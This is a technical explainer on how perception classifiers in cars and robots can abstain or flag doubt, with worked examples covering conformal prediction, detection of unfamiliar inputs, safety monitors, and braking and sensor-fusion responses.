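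The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but a bad classifier needs larger sets and so abstains more often. The engineer also needs enough calibration cases for the chosen allowance, which means at least 9,999 for an allowance of one in 10,000. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so every set has to contain every class.

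The 90% is an average over all new images and all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so it does not apply to each kind of image or each calibration set separately. About one in 20 calibration sets of 99 images would give a true coverage of roughly 85% or less.

The assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Fog or a new city can break this assumption, as can treating every frame of a video as a separate case. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) measured the effect on simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. They calibrated on individual steps and tested in buildings outside the training data. For one navigation model, the sets of possible moves contained the right move 85% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

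Feliren and colleagues then used one score per route, taken from its worst step. Coverage of individual steps rose to 96.5%, but the average set grew from 2.6 to 6.7 moves. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes covered at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. The share was lower in the new buildings, missing the target for all but one of the reported combinations of model and dataset. For a pedestrian classifier, the equivalent is one score per encounter, taken from the frame in which the person was hardest to recognise.

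### When people are one case in a hundred

A classifier that outputs a set of possible classes can meet an average coverage guarantee and still be wrong about every case in a small class. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are people and the rest are bins, signs and parked cars. A 99% coverage target allows the set to omit the right class in 100 cases. The classifier could leave "person" out of the set for all 100 people, include the right class for everything else and still meet the target.

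To prevent this, the engineer calibrates each class separately. With 99 images of people and a 1% allowance, the cut-off for "person" is the largest of their 99 scores. If the classifier gave the hardest person to recognise a probability of 0.02 for "person", every new object with at least that probability will have "person" in its set. On average, this will include at least 99% of people. It will also include many bins and bushes, and the machine will abstain on them. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses the same kind of class-by-class calibration to limit how often a robot's software wrongly predicts that a reworded instruction will help. Children would need their own calibration group, just as they need their own error limit. Separate cut-offs do not help a person if the detector draws no box around them.

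It also matters whether the engineer groups the calibration cases by their true class or by the class that the network predicted. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) groups them by predicted class, because a machine in use does not have the true class. Its networks label each pixel of street scenes, filmed from bicycles in Lisbon, as path, object or background, but decline those whose uncertainty is above a threshold. This limits the share of "path" labels that are wrong, not the share of people whom the network labels "path". If 500,000 pixels in an image have the label "path", a 1% limit allows 5,000 errors, enough to cover a pedestrian 100 pixels tall.

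The three networks in the Lisbon test differed in how well they could abstain. Mask2Former was the most accurate, at 97.3% of pixels, and the best calibrated. But its average uncertainty was almost the same for wrong pixels (1.08) as for right ones (1.07), while for DINOv2 the figures were 0.85 and 0.34. When uncertainties are this close together, small changes in a threshold have large effects. Mask2Former declined to classify 227 million pixels at a target error rate of 1%, but under one million at 2%. The third network, SegFormer, had a high error rate on accepted "path" pixels at every target. Other models produced most of the reference labels and people checked only a sample, so some of these errors may be in the labels.

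### Abstention that nobody notices

A detector also abstains, in effect, wherever it reports nothing. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) tested two networks for search-and-rescue robots on simulated images of a disaster arena and on photographs of a physical copy. Between the simulated images and the photographs, a YOLO network's calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.035 and its accuracy rose from 54% to 98.5%. However, these figures cover only the pixels that the network labelled, and the share of pixels it labelled fell from 6% to 1%. An assessor who checked only accuracy and calibration would have approved a network that left 99% of the real scene unlabelled.

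The other network, which classifies terrain, gave almost all of its probability to one class whether it was right or wrong. Its conformal scores were therefore nearly identical, and standard conformal prediction put all five classes in every set, so coverage was 100% but the sets ruled nothing out. An adaptive method, which loosens its criterion for including classes after each error and tightens it after each success, covered 90.7% of cases against a target of 90%, with an average of 3.5 classes per set.

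Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend the adaptive method and suggest referring any set with more than one class to a person. The sets contain an average of 3.5 of the five classes, so the robot would refer most of its decisions. The method also needs the true class after each prediction, which a robot in a collapsed building rarely gets.

### Robots that ask for help

The clearest practical use of conformal sets has been in robots that take spoken or written instructions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction then selects a set of these options. If a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the set may include an option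 for each, and the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 examples and tightened the error allowance so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the particular examples they had drawn.

| Experiment | Success without help | Success with help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, real robot in an office kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |
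| Ren and colleagues, real arm sorting toy food | 38% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Feliren and colleagues, simulated navigation | 71% | 91% | 32% ask rate |
| Liu and colleagues, simulated arm | 63% | 72% | 49% of decisions |

In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it applies only if the arm can carry out the plan, the person answers correctly and the software has correctly identified the objects on the counter. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, the robot's plans still met the target, but it would have had to ask in 86% of cases.

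A robot that asks for help more often generally succeeds more often, if the answers are good. Feliren and colleagues' robot reached 77% success at an ask rate of 6% and 99% at an ask rate of 69%, but its answers came from a simulator that was never wrong. In Liu and colleagues' tests, another trained network took over when the robot asked for help. On the longest tasks, that network made 66% of the decisions for one model, yet success reached only 43%.

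The timing of the questions also matters. When Liu and colleagues had the robot ask just as often but at random moments, the success rate for the model in the table was 65.5% instead of 72%. Across three models and four groups of tasks, their method met its success target in 11 of 12 cases, but the targets ranged from 35% to 80%, which would be far too low for any task in which failure could injure someone.

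Later work tries to improve the probabilities used to build the sets. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a model first list what the user might have meant and then judge each option against those meanings. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements rather than to answer a question. On a real arm with an 85% target, asking for clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration, which is only three more successes in the 20 ambiguous trials per task.

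Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 1,000 pairs of clear and ambiguous kitchen instructions. All of the methods had difficulty, and they concluded that the models' raw scores are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. The newest language models they used were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the result may not hold for current ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that exchangeability is less plausible when each action changes what the robot faces next, and better models would not remove this statistical problem.

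There is no time to get an answer from a person when a car is approaching a pedestrian, and little when a robot arm is beside a worker. Here, a set of possible positions can be more useful than a set of classes. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal prediction to calculate regions that should contain a person's joints over the next moments. On recorded human movements, the miss rate was 1.6 in 10,000. The median volume of the regions was 7.6 times smaller than under the walking-speed model of ISO 13855, so a robot could keep working closer to people. A version that assumed normally distributed errors instead of using conformal cut-offs did not meet a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

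### WisdomNet and the aim of zero errors

Tran and Aygun aim for a classifier that makes no errors. They train an ordinary network and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then add a "reject" output and train the network further on those images alone, with "reject" as the correct answer. The method first appeared in a journal as *WisdomNet* (2021), before the 2026 version of the paper.

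WisdomNet made no errors in any of the two-class tests shown in the table. The last column gives the highest true error rate, among the cases WisdomNet answers, that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence.

| Test | Test cases | Errors before | Declined by WisdomNet | Possible true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 57 | 1.8% | 10% | 5.7% |
| Radar returns | 81 | 3.7% | 13.6% | 4.2% |
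| Banknotes | 137 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 400 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 1,991 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.16% |

Even the largest test, on handwritten digits, cannot rule out an error rate 16 times the limit of 0.0001 in the car example. The number of declined cases is moderate compared with the errors avoided. WisdomNet declined 84 digits to remove 11 errors, and 26 photographs of cats and dogs to remove ten. But a car that makes ten decisions a second and declines 4.2% of them would decline one every 2.4 seconds on average.

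The share of declined cases rises quickly on harder problems. When the original banknote network was less than 91% accurate, WisdomNet declined up to half of the test cases. With five digits instead of two, a network with a single "reject" output declined more than half of the cases. Using a separate "reject" output for each digit reduced this to 9.8%, again with no errors, but the share declined was much higher with all ten digits. A road classifier usually has more than two classes, and its images are far more varied than handwritten digits.

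A classifier that declines everything also makes no errors, and Tran and Aygun acknowledge that WisdomNet could end up doing this if the extra training never stopped. They give no rule for when to stop, so the zeros may partly reflect stopping points that happened to suit the test images. They also reject the simpler option of thresholding the confidence score, because networks sometimes give a wrong class a score above 0.95 and a threshold strict enough to catch those errors would decline too many cases, but they report no figures for this. An engineer would need the original network's risk-coverage curve to tell whether WisdomNet declines fewer cases than a threshold with the same error rate.

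## Detecting inputs the classifier was not trained for

An abstention threshold catches an unfamiliar object only if the classifier gives it a low confidence score, but a classifier can be more confident about such an object than about anything in its training data. Engineers therefore often add a separate test for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

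Suppose a classifier sees only one feature of an object, its height divided by its width, written $x$. In the training data, cyclists have ratios near 1 and pedestrians near 3. A very small network could compute these logits:

$$z_{\text{pedestrian}} = \max(0,\, x-2) \qquad z_{\text{cyclist}} = \max(0,\, 2-x)$$

A person with a ratio of 3 gets logits of 1 and 0, so the confidence score for pedestrian is 0.73. A lamp post with a ratio of 12 gets logits of 10 and 0, so its pedestrian score is 0.99995, far higher than that of any person in the training data.

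The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is called a ReLU, and many image networks use it or a similar function. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that large ReLU networks behave the same way. The proof has four steps.

1. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a straight-line function of the input.
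2. Because the number of regions is finite, anyone who keeps moving outwards in one direction eventually enters a region and never leaves it.
3. In that last region each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between two logits keeps growing unless their rates are the same.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the highest score approaches 1.

Temperature scaling does not prevent this. A temperature of 2 lowers the lamp post's score to 0.993, but the score is back at 0.99995 for an object with a ratio of 22. Some other designs, such as radial basis function networks, do not have the problem. Each unit in such a network responds to how close the input is to a stored example. When an input is far from all the examples, every logit shrinks to zero and the classes get equal scores.

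The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be moved outwards without limit. Hein and colleagues still found that ordinary networks could be very confident about images of noise. They reduced this confidence by making half of each training batch noise and training the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes on those images. Confidence also fell on photographs from unrelated collections, and accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

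### Four scores for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs flags any input whose highest softmax score, $\max_i p_i$, is below a threshold. This score is low when two known classes have similar logits. The detector would therefore miss the lamp post but flag a distant figure who could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, although both classes are familiar.

The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps:

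$$S(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

A low energy score suggests an unfamiliar input. Softmax gives the same confidence, 0.94, for logits of 4, 1 and 0 as for logits of −6, −9 and −10, but the energy scores are 4.07 and −5.93. The energy score therefore falls when the evidence for every class is weak. However, the lamp post scores 10.0, higher than any pedestrian in the training data, so this check also fails to flag it.

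A third method measures distance in the network's features, the numbers that it calculates just before the logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual version, the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Here $h$ contains the new object's features, $\mu_c$ is their average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary. With one feature, the formula gives the squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. If pedestrians have an average ratio of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the lamp post is 18 standard deviations away, and the monitor flags it. But the method works only if the network has a feature that differs between the new object and the familiar ones.

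Reconstruction error is computed with a second network, an autoencoder, and doesn't use the classifier. The autoencoder learns to compress training images and rebuild them. The score is the difference between an image and its rebuilt version, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2$. It tends to be large for patterns the autoencoder has not learned, but it can also be large for a familiar street with a lot of detail. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, warn that reconstruction error may be unreliable for complex images.

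### Results for new kinds of object

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on one of the most accurate public classifiers of web photographs. The table gives the best result for some of their test sets.

| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted |
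|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier set | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The new set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has 655 photographs that human labellers once mistakenly put into one of the 1,000 known classes, so they look much like those classes. More than half show something closely related to the original label, such as another breed of dog. A car that confuses two breeds will still brake for a dog, but confusing classes is dangerous when the nearest known class calls for a different response. For example, a car might classify someone on a mobility scooter as a motorcyclist and expect them to stay in their lane.

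Even the lower figures in the table are optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose one in advance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that the particular pairing of classifier and detector accounts for over 20% of the variation in performance, and that training a classifier to be more accurate can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the classifier changes.

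Errors in the test sets can also distort results. Many papers report the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Vision-language models, which match images to text, offer another approach. The engineer gives the model the names of the known classes and a list of other things that might appear. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to known names:

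$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\,\text{sim}/0.01}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\,\text{sim}/0.01} + \sum_{\text{other}} e^{\,\text{sim}/0.01}}$$

Suppose a picture of a recumbent tricycle has a similarity of 0.30 to "bicycle" and 0.32 to "recumbent tricycle". If both names are on the lists, the known share is 0.12 and the monitor flags the picture. If nobody thought to list recumbent tricycles, the share can be close to 1.

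Rozumnyi and colleagues' results depended just as heavily on the list of other names. Their best vision-language model wrongly accepted 71.8% of Fi-ImageNet-1k without such a list, 68.9% with names from a general dictionary, and 51.3% with the names of 20 near relatives of each known class, written by a language model. With the true names of the unfamiliar objects, it accepted only 6.0%. A developer can't have that last list, but a list of near relatives takes little work to make and is worth adding for wheelchairs, scooters, animals and loads that fall off lorries.

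### Results for familiar objects in new conditions

A classifier may encounter an object outside its known classes, or a condition such as fog that changes the whole image without adding a new class. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) recommends a separate monitor for each, one that searches parts of the image for new objects and one that compares the whole image with the training data. By the paper's definition, fog is a rare case only for a network that has not trained on it, so adding foggy images to the training data can stop it from being one.

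Changed conditions also make unfamiliar objects harder to detect. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar objects on images in which the weather, light or sensor noise had changed for familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. Detectors that relied on the training data fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. In fog, for example, a familiar car and an unfamiliar mattress both look very different from clear-weather training data, so the size of that difference no longer separates them. The paper's method adjusts to the current conditions and scored at least nine percentage points higher on the changed images, but the test batches mixed familiar and unfamiliar objects, while most stretches of road contain nothing unfamiliar.

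An alarm about conditions is useful only if the classifier performs worse in them. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that designers want a classifier to keep working when an image is slightly noisy or comes from another camera. A monitor that flags every such change would stop the car when it could drive safely. Engineers should therefore check the classifier's miss rates on flagged and unflagged images, as well as how well the monitor separates clear images from foggy ones.

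A classifier can also misclassify inputs that resemble its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network that failed to learn one traffic sign, even though the sign is part of the operating domain. A distance score is unlikely to flag that sign if the training data contained it. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for unfamiliar inputs did worse at catching ordinary misclassifications. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing the detection of unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications together, which is sensible for a car because either error can hurt someone.

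### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of familiar frames would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour. At the usual benchmark setting, which rejects 5% of familiar images, it would raise about 5,400. If it scored 20 boxes in each frame instead of the whole image, a 1% error rate per box would produce about 21,600. An unfamiliar object that matters may appear only once in many hours, so nearly every alarm would be false.

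Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames before the system raises an alarm. The table is for a hypothetical monitor that flags 1% of normal frames and 70% of frames showing an unfamiliar object, assuming that errors in different frames are independent.

| Rule | False alarms an hour | Unfamiliar objects caught within five frames |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged frame | 1,080 | 99.8% |
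| Two in a row | 11 | 86% |
| Three in a row | 0.1 | 55% |
| Three of the last five | 0.6 | 84% |

Waiting for a third flagged frame adds at least 67 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 0.7 metres. The delay grows if the monitor misses frames. At a 70% detection rate, getting three flagged frames in a row takes 6.4 frames on average, or 0.21 seconds. At 35%, the rate implied by the Fi-ImageNet-1k result, it takes 34 frames, or 1.1 seconds, and the car travels almost 13 metres. Requiring three flagged frames out of the last five is usually better, because one missed frame does not restart the count.

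These gains shrink when errors cluster. If a low sun causes false alarms in bursts of ten frames, the same 1,080 flagged frames form 108 bursts an hour, and all of them satisfy the three-in-a-row rule. A rule of 11 in a row would remove them, but it adds a third of a second of delay and 3.7 metres of travel. An engineer should measure false alarms per hour on continuous drives, because a percentage from shuffled photographs does not show how the errors cluster.

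### What a monitor can learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every possible set of unfamiliar objects as the training data grow.

One reason a detector can fail is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look identical. Suppose a grey shape in the rain could be either a pedestrian, which is familiar, or someone on an unfamiliar kind of scooter. If scooters make up 10% of such shapes, the detector with the fewest errors accepts the shape. If they make up 90%, it rejects the shape. The training data are the same in both cases because they contain no scooters, so a method that learns from them produces the same detector, which makes more errors than necessary in one of the two cases.

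Fang and colleagues proved that learning can also fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because the data do not show where the boundary lies. They found that it can succeed under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style. They conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of their paper, extends these limits to detection measured by AUROC.

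Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they proved that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is at least some known distance from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. This may explain why detectors do so well on plants. On a road, though, nobody can guarantee that an unusual vehicle will differ from a bicycle by a minimum amount.

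Li, Lu and colleagues object on more practical grounds that the common scores do not measure whether an input belongs to an unknown class. Softmax and energy scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, but a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required a feature that separates cats from dogs.

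The usual remedies also had limits when tested. Disagreement among an ensemble's members indicates uncertainty, but training them on more examples of familiar objects reduces that disagreement, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of odd images cut its accuracy under changed conditions by more than ten percentage points. An extra "none of these" class worked only for objects similar to its training examples. When those examples were cups and skyscrapers, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

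*Decodable but Not Detectable* replies that part of the apparent failure comes from faulty benchmarks and can be fixed, but agrees that current scores fall short of the best possible detector. Rozumnyi and colleagues' 6.0% result also qualifies the argument, because large vision-language models do have features that separate most unfamiliar objects from known classes. However, engineers need to know the names of those objects to use the features. Neither reply shows that a general detector is feasible. An engineer can still use these scores for a stated list of hazards, such as animals, fallen loads and unusual vehicles, if the tests include real examples of each.

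### Objects without a box

A person without a box has no score, so a monitor for missed people needs evidence that does not depend on the detector's output.

Lidar is the most direct source. Software can group the lidar returns that rise above the road and raise an alarm if a group has no matching box. Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. An adult 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide produces about 22 returns at 40 metres and five at 80. If the software requires ten returns, to ignore spray and leaves, it first reacts to the adult at about 59 metres and to a child 1.1 metres tall and 0.35 metres wide only at about 40. Forty metres is enough to stop from 40 km/h, but from 100 km/h even emergency braking at 7 m/s² takes 55 metres.

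The comparison must also run early enough to leave room to stop. A similar check in the Cruise taxi triggered the brakes too late.

Tracking history can reveal a person whom the detector found earlier and then lost. A person in open view cannot simply disappear, so if a track ends there, the software can keep the person's last position and raise an alarm. At 30 frames a second, a detector that misses 5% of frames independently would trigger 5,400 alarms an hour for each person in view. Waiting for four missed frames in a row cuts this to fewer than one an hour and delays the alarm by a tenth of a second. Tracking cannot help someone the detector never found, such as a person whose clothing prevents detection from the start.

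A second model can find some of those people if it makes different errors. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, only one pedestrian in 400 would be missed by both. But small and half-hidden people are hard for both to detect, so their misses overlap. If both miss the same 4% of pedestrians, the second detector catches only one in five of the people the first one misses. A model that performs a different task may help more than another detector trained on the same labels.

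Schmidt and colleagues use a network that labels every pixel and attaches an uncertainty to each label, then groups uncertain pixels into possible objects. For each of $K$ classes the network outputs a number $\kappa$ that represents the evidence for it, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + \dots + \kappa_K}$$

With three classes, values of 1, 1 and 1 give an uncertainty of 1, and values of 28, 1 and 1 give 0.1. A fallen box can therefore stand out from the road even if no detector has a class for it. The method fails if the network confidently labels the object "road". Schmidt and colleagues also added artificial fog to a collection of pictures of objects on roads, so developers can test for a new object and new conditions together.

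*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares the whole image with clear reference images, so it needs no bounding boxes. The tests used several kinds of artificial image damage at five strengths, all different from the damage used in training. Such a monitor cannot show where a missed person is, and on a clear day it will not react to a person in unusual clothes. It can warn that the image is poor enough to make misses more likely, which Tesla's camera monitor failed to do in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

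### SPROUT and other second opinions

SPROUT, a monitor developed by Khokhar and colleagues, is added to an existing classifier and needs only that classifier's inputs and outputs. It calculates up to nine measures of uncertainty, including the highest softmax score, reconstruction error and agreement with other classifiers. A small additional classifier uses these measures to accept or reject each answer. For images, Khokhar and colleagues trained the additional classifier on three collections of photographs and tested it on a fourth, so the results give some idea of how well it works on unfamiliar collections.

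SPROUT cut one network's error rate on photographs of food from 16.7% to 3.3%, catching about 80% of the errors. It caught almost all the errors on a collection of small everyday photographs, but few on flowers and faces. Its best result was on records of network traffic, where a simple classifier was wrong 22.63% of the time and SPROUT removed every error by rejecting 22.64% of the answers. However, a car could not abstain on more than a fifth of its decisions, and none of the tests used driving or robot data.

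Most of SPROUT's benefit on images seems to come from comparing the classifier's output with that of other networks. Agreement with them had a weight of 48% in the decision to accept or reject, compared with 18% for the highest softmax score and 9% for reconstruction error. Running those networks is slow, and the whole process took about five times as long as the classifier alone. If a classifier needs 10 milliseconds, the whole process would take about 50, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. A developer can drop the slow measures, but should then remeasure the share of errors SPROUT catches.

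A vision-language model could provide a broader check by using the whole scene, for example detecting that a road is flooded or that a police officer is directing traffic against the lights. The Fi-ImageNet-1k figures are for single photographs and don't measure this ability. Response time limits the model's use. If it takes one second to respond, a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in that time, so the model may help the car choose a cautious speed but cannot protect someone who has just stepped off the kerb.

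### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Many newer robots use a policy, a network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, so there may be no class or box to check. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, describes the danger as silent failure, in which the robot keeps moving normally although its picture of the world is wrong. Or, who runs a company called STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

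$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If a pallet blocks its view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the movement is unsafe however confident the policy is.

Failure detectors look for signs that a task is going wrong. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes FAIL-Detect, which learns signals that tend to accompany failure without needing examples of failure. FAIL-Detect uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during the task, because a signal that is normal while a gripper closes may indicate failure while the arm moves freely. A later method adds a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, and uses recent history to anticipate failures.

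The threshold has to be set using the false alarm rate over the whole task. If a robot makes 600 checks in a one-minute task and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 99.8% of good runs will contain at least one false alarm. If the engineer instead allows false alarms in 5% of good runs, a robot that does 60 tasks an hour will still stop needlessly an average of three times an hour.

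Calibrating a detector on successful runs alone can limit false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee what share of failures the detector will catch. To measure that share, and how much warning each alarm gives before the harm, a developer needs recorded failures. *World Model Failure Classification* points out that robots often produce plenty of these during training. Those failures include dropped boxes and missed grasps, but a developer has to stage contact with people using dummies or simulation.

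## Deciding what the machine does when the classifier is in doubt

A classifier can raise an alarm instead of giving a class, but the car will still be moving, so the designer has to choose a response in advance. The least demanding response is to treat an unknown object as a person. Slowing down, checking another sensor, stopping, or asking a human generally demands more, and each can add danger in the wrong situation.

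### Treating the object as a person

A car that treats an unknown object as a person leaves more room and allows for the object moving into its path. This is usually safe at the roadside, where a dark shape might be a bin or a crouching child, and it adds a second or two to the trip. But it increases the danger if the car swerves into the next lane to give a plastic bag the space a person would need.

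Assuming that an unidentified object is a pedestrian can also lead the planner to underestimate how far it could move. Suppose an object is 10 metres to the side of the car's path and the car will arrive in three seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 4.8 metres and cannot reach the path, but a cyclist at 5 metres a second covers 15 metres and can. If the classifier can't tell which it is, the planner should keep both forecasts and choose a speed that is safe under either. A general version of this rule, given by Or, lets a machine carry out an action only if it meets every safety limit in every state that the evidence leaves possible. If the evidence rules out too little, the car cannot even pass a parked van, because someone might be behind it.

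### Slowing down

A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 14.4 metres from 40 km/h and in 9.1 metres from 30 km/h. If a person steps out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits them at 28 km/h. Slowing down also lets the camera capture more frames of an object before the car reaches it.

Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a driver follows one second behind at 40 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 7 m/s², the driver hits it at about 32 km/h, even when braking just as hard. If it slows at 2.5 m/s², the driver can keep more than half of the 11-metre gap. A car should therefore slow gently on weak evidence, while there is still time, and brake hard only when the evidence is strong or the distance is very short.

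To set the speed of their student racing car, Manchingal and colleagues convert the output of its random-set network, which gives confidence to sets of classes, into a probability $p_i$ for each of the seven track classes. The software then calculates the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.81 when all seven classes are equally likely. The car ran at the planner's full speed when entropy was below 2.2. As entropy rose above that, the software reduced the speed to 90%, 80% and then 60%, and at 2.6 it cut the throttle entirely.

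The dataset had 919 ordinary images, 184 of them for testing, and 268 more of fallen cones, random cones and confusing turns. The baselines were an ordinary network and a Bayesian one, which represents uncertainty about its weights. The table gives their accuracy on the seven classes and on a simpler version with only left, straight and right.

| Network | Seven classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
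| Random-set | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian | 56.5% | 82.6% |

On seven classes, the random-set network classified 14 more test images correctly than the ordinary one. On a normal lap, the car kept close to full speed for about 35 seconds, slowed briefly at more complex turns and nearly stopped in some tight sections. On a track with random and fallen cones, it slowed for long stretches and often nearly stopped.

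The speed control worked as intended, but only the random-set network drove the car, so the experiment does not show that the other networks would have driven less safely. The results are also speed commands, not counts of how often the car hit cones or left the track.

Slowing in steps could work on roads, but it would need different thresholds. The racing car still runs at full speed at an entropy of 2, the value for an even split between four classes. A road classifier split evenly between "pedestrian" and "empty road" has an entropy of only 1, so the same thresholds would not slow the car. A road car's rule has to depend on which classes are in doubt and how much harm each mistake would do. The racing car also had no pedestrians to avoid and no traffic behind it.

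### Checking another sensor

When the camera is in doubt, lidar or radar may settle the question without delaying anyone. How much protection this adds depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with probability

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, that blinds both at once. The shared misses alone come to one in 10,000, and the total is

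$$0.0001 + 0.0009^2 \approx 0.000101$$

or about one in 9,900. The pair is then about 100 times worse than the independent figure and only about ten times better than one channel. A third channel that the same fog blinds would leave the rate at one in 10,000. Cutting the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth would improve it to about one in 91,000, so engineers often gain more by removing shared causes, such as a common power supply or common training data, than by adding channels.

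The figure of one tenth is invented, but a developer can test the assumption of independence fairly easily. If the true rate of joint misses is one in 10,000, a test with 30,000 separate pedestrians has a 95% chance of including at least one. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million pedestrians with no joint miss.

The designer also has to decide what the machine does when the channels disagree. Suppose each channel also raises a false alarm in one in 1,000 clear scenes, and all errors are independent.

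| Rule for braking | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel is enough | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Both must agree | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

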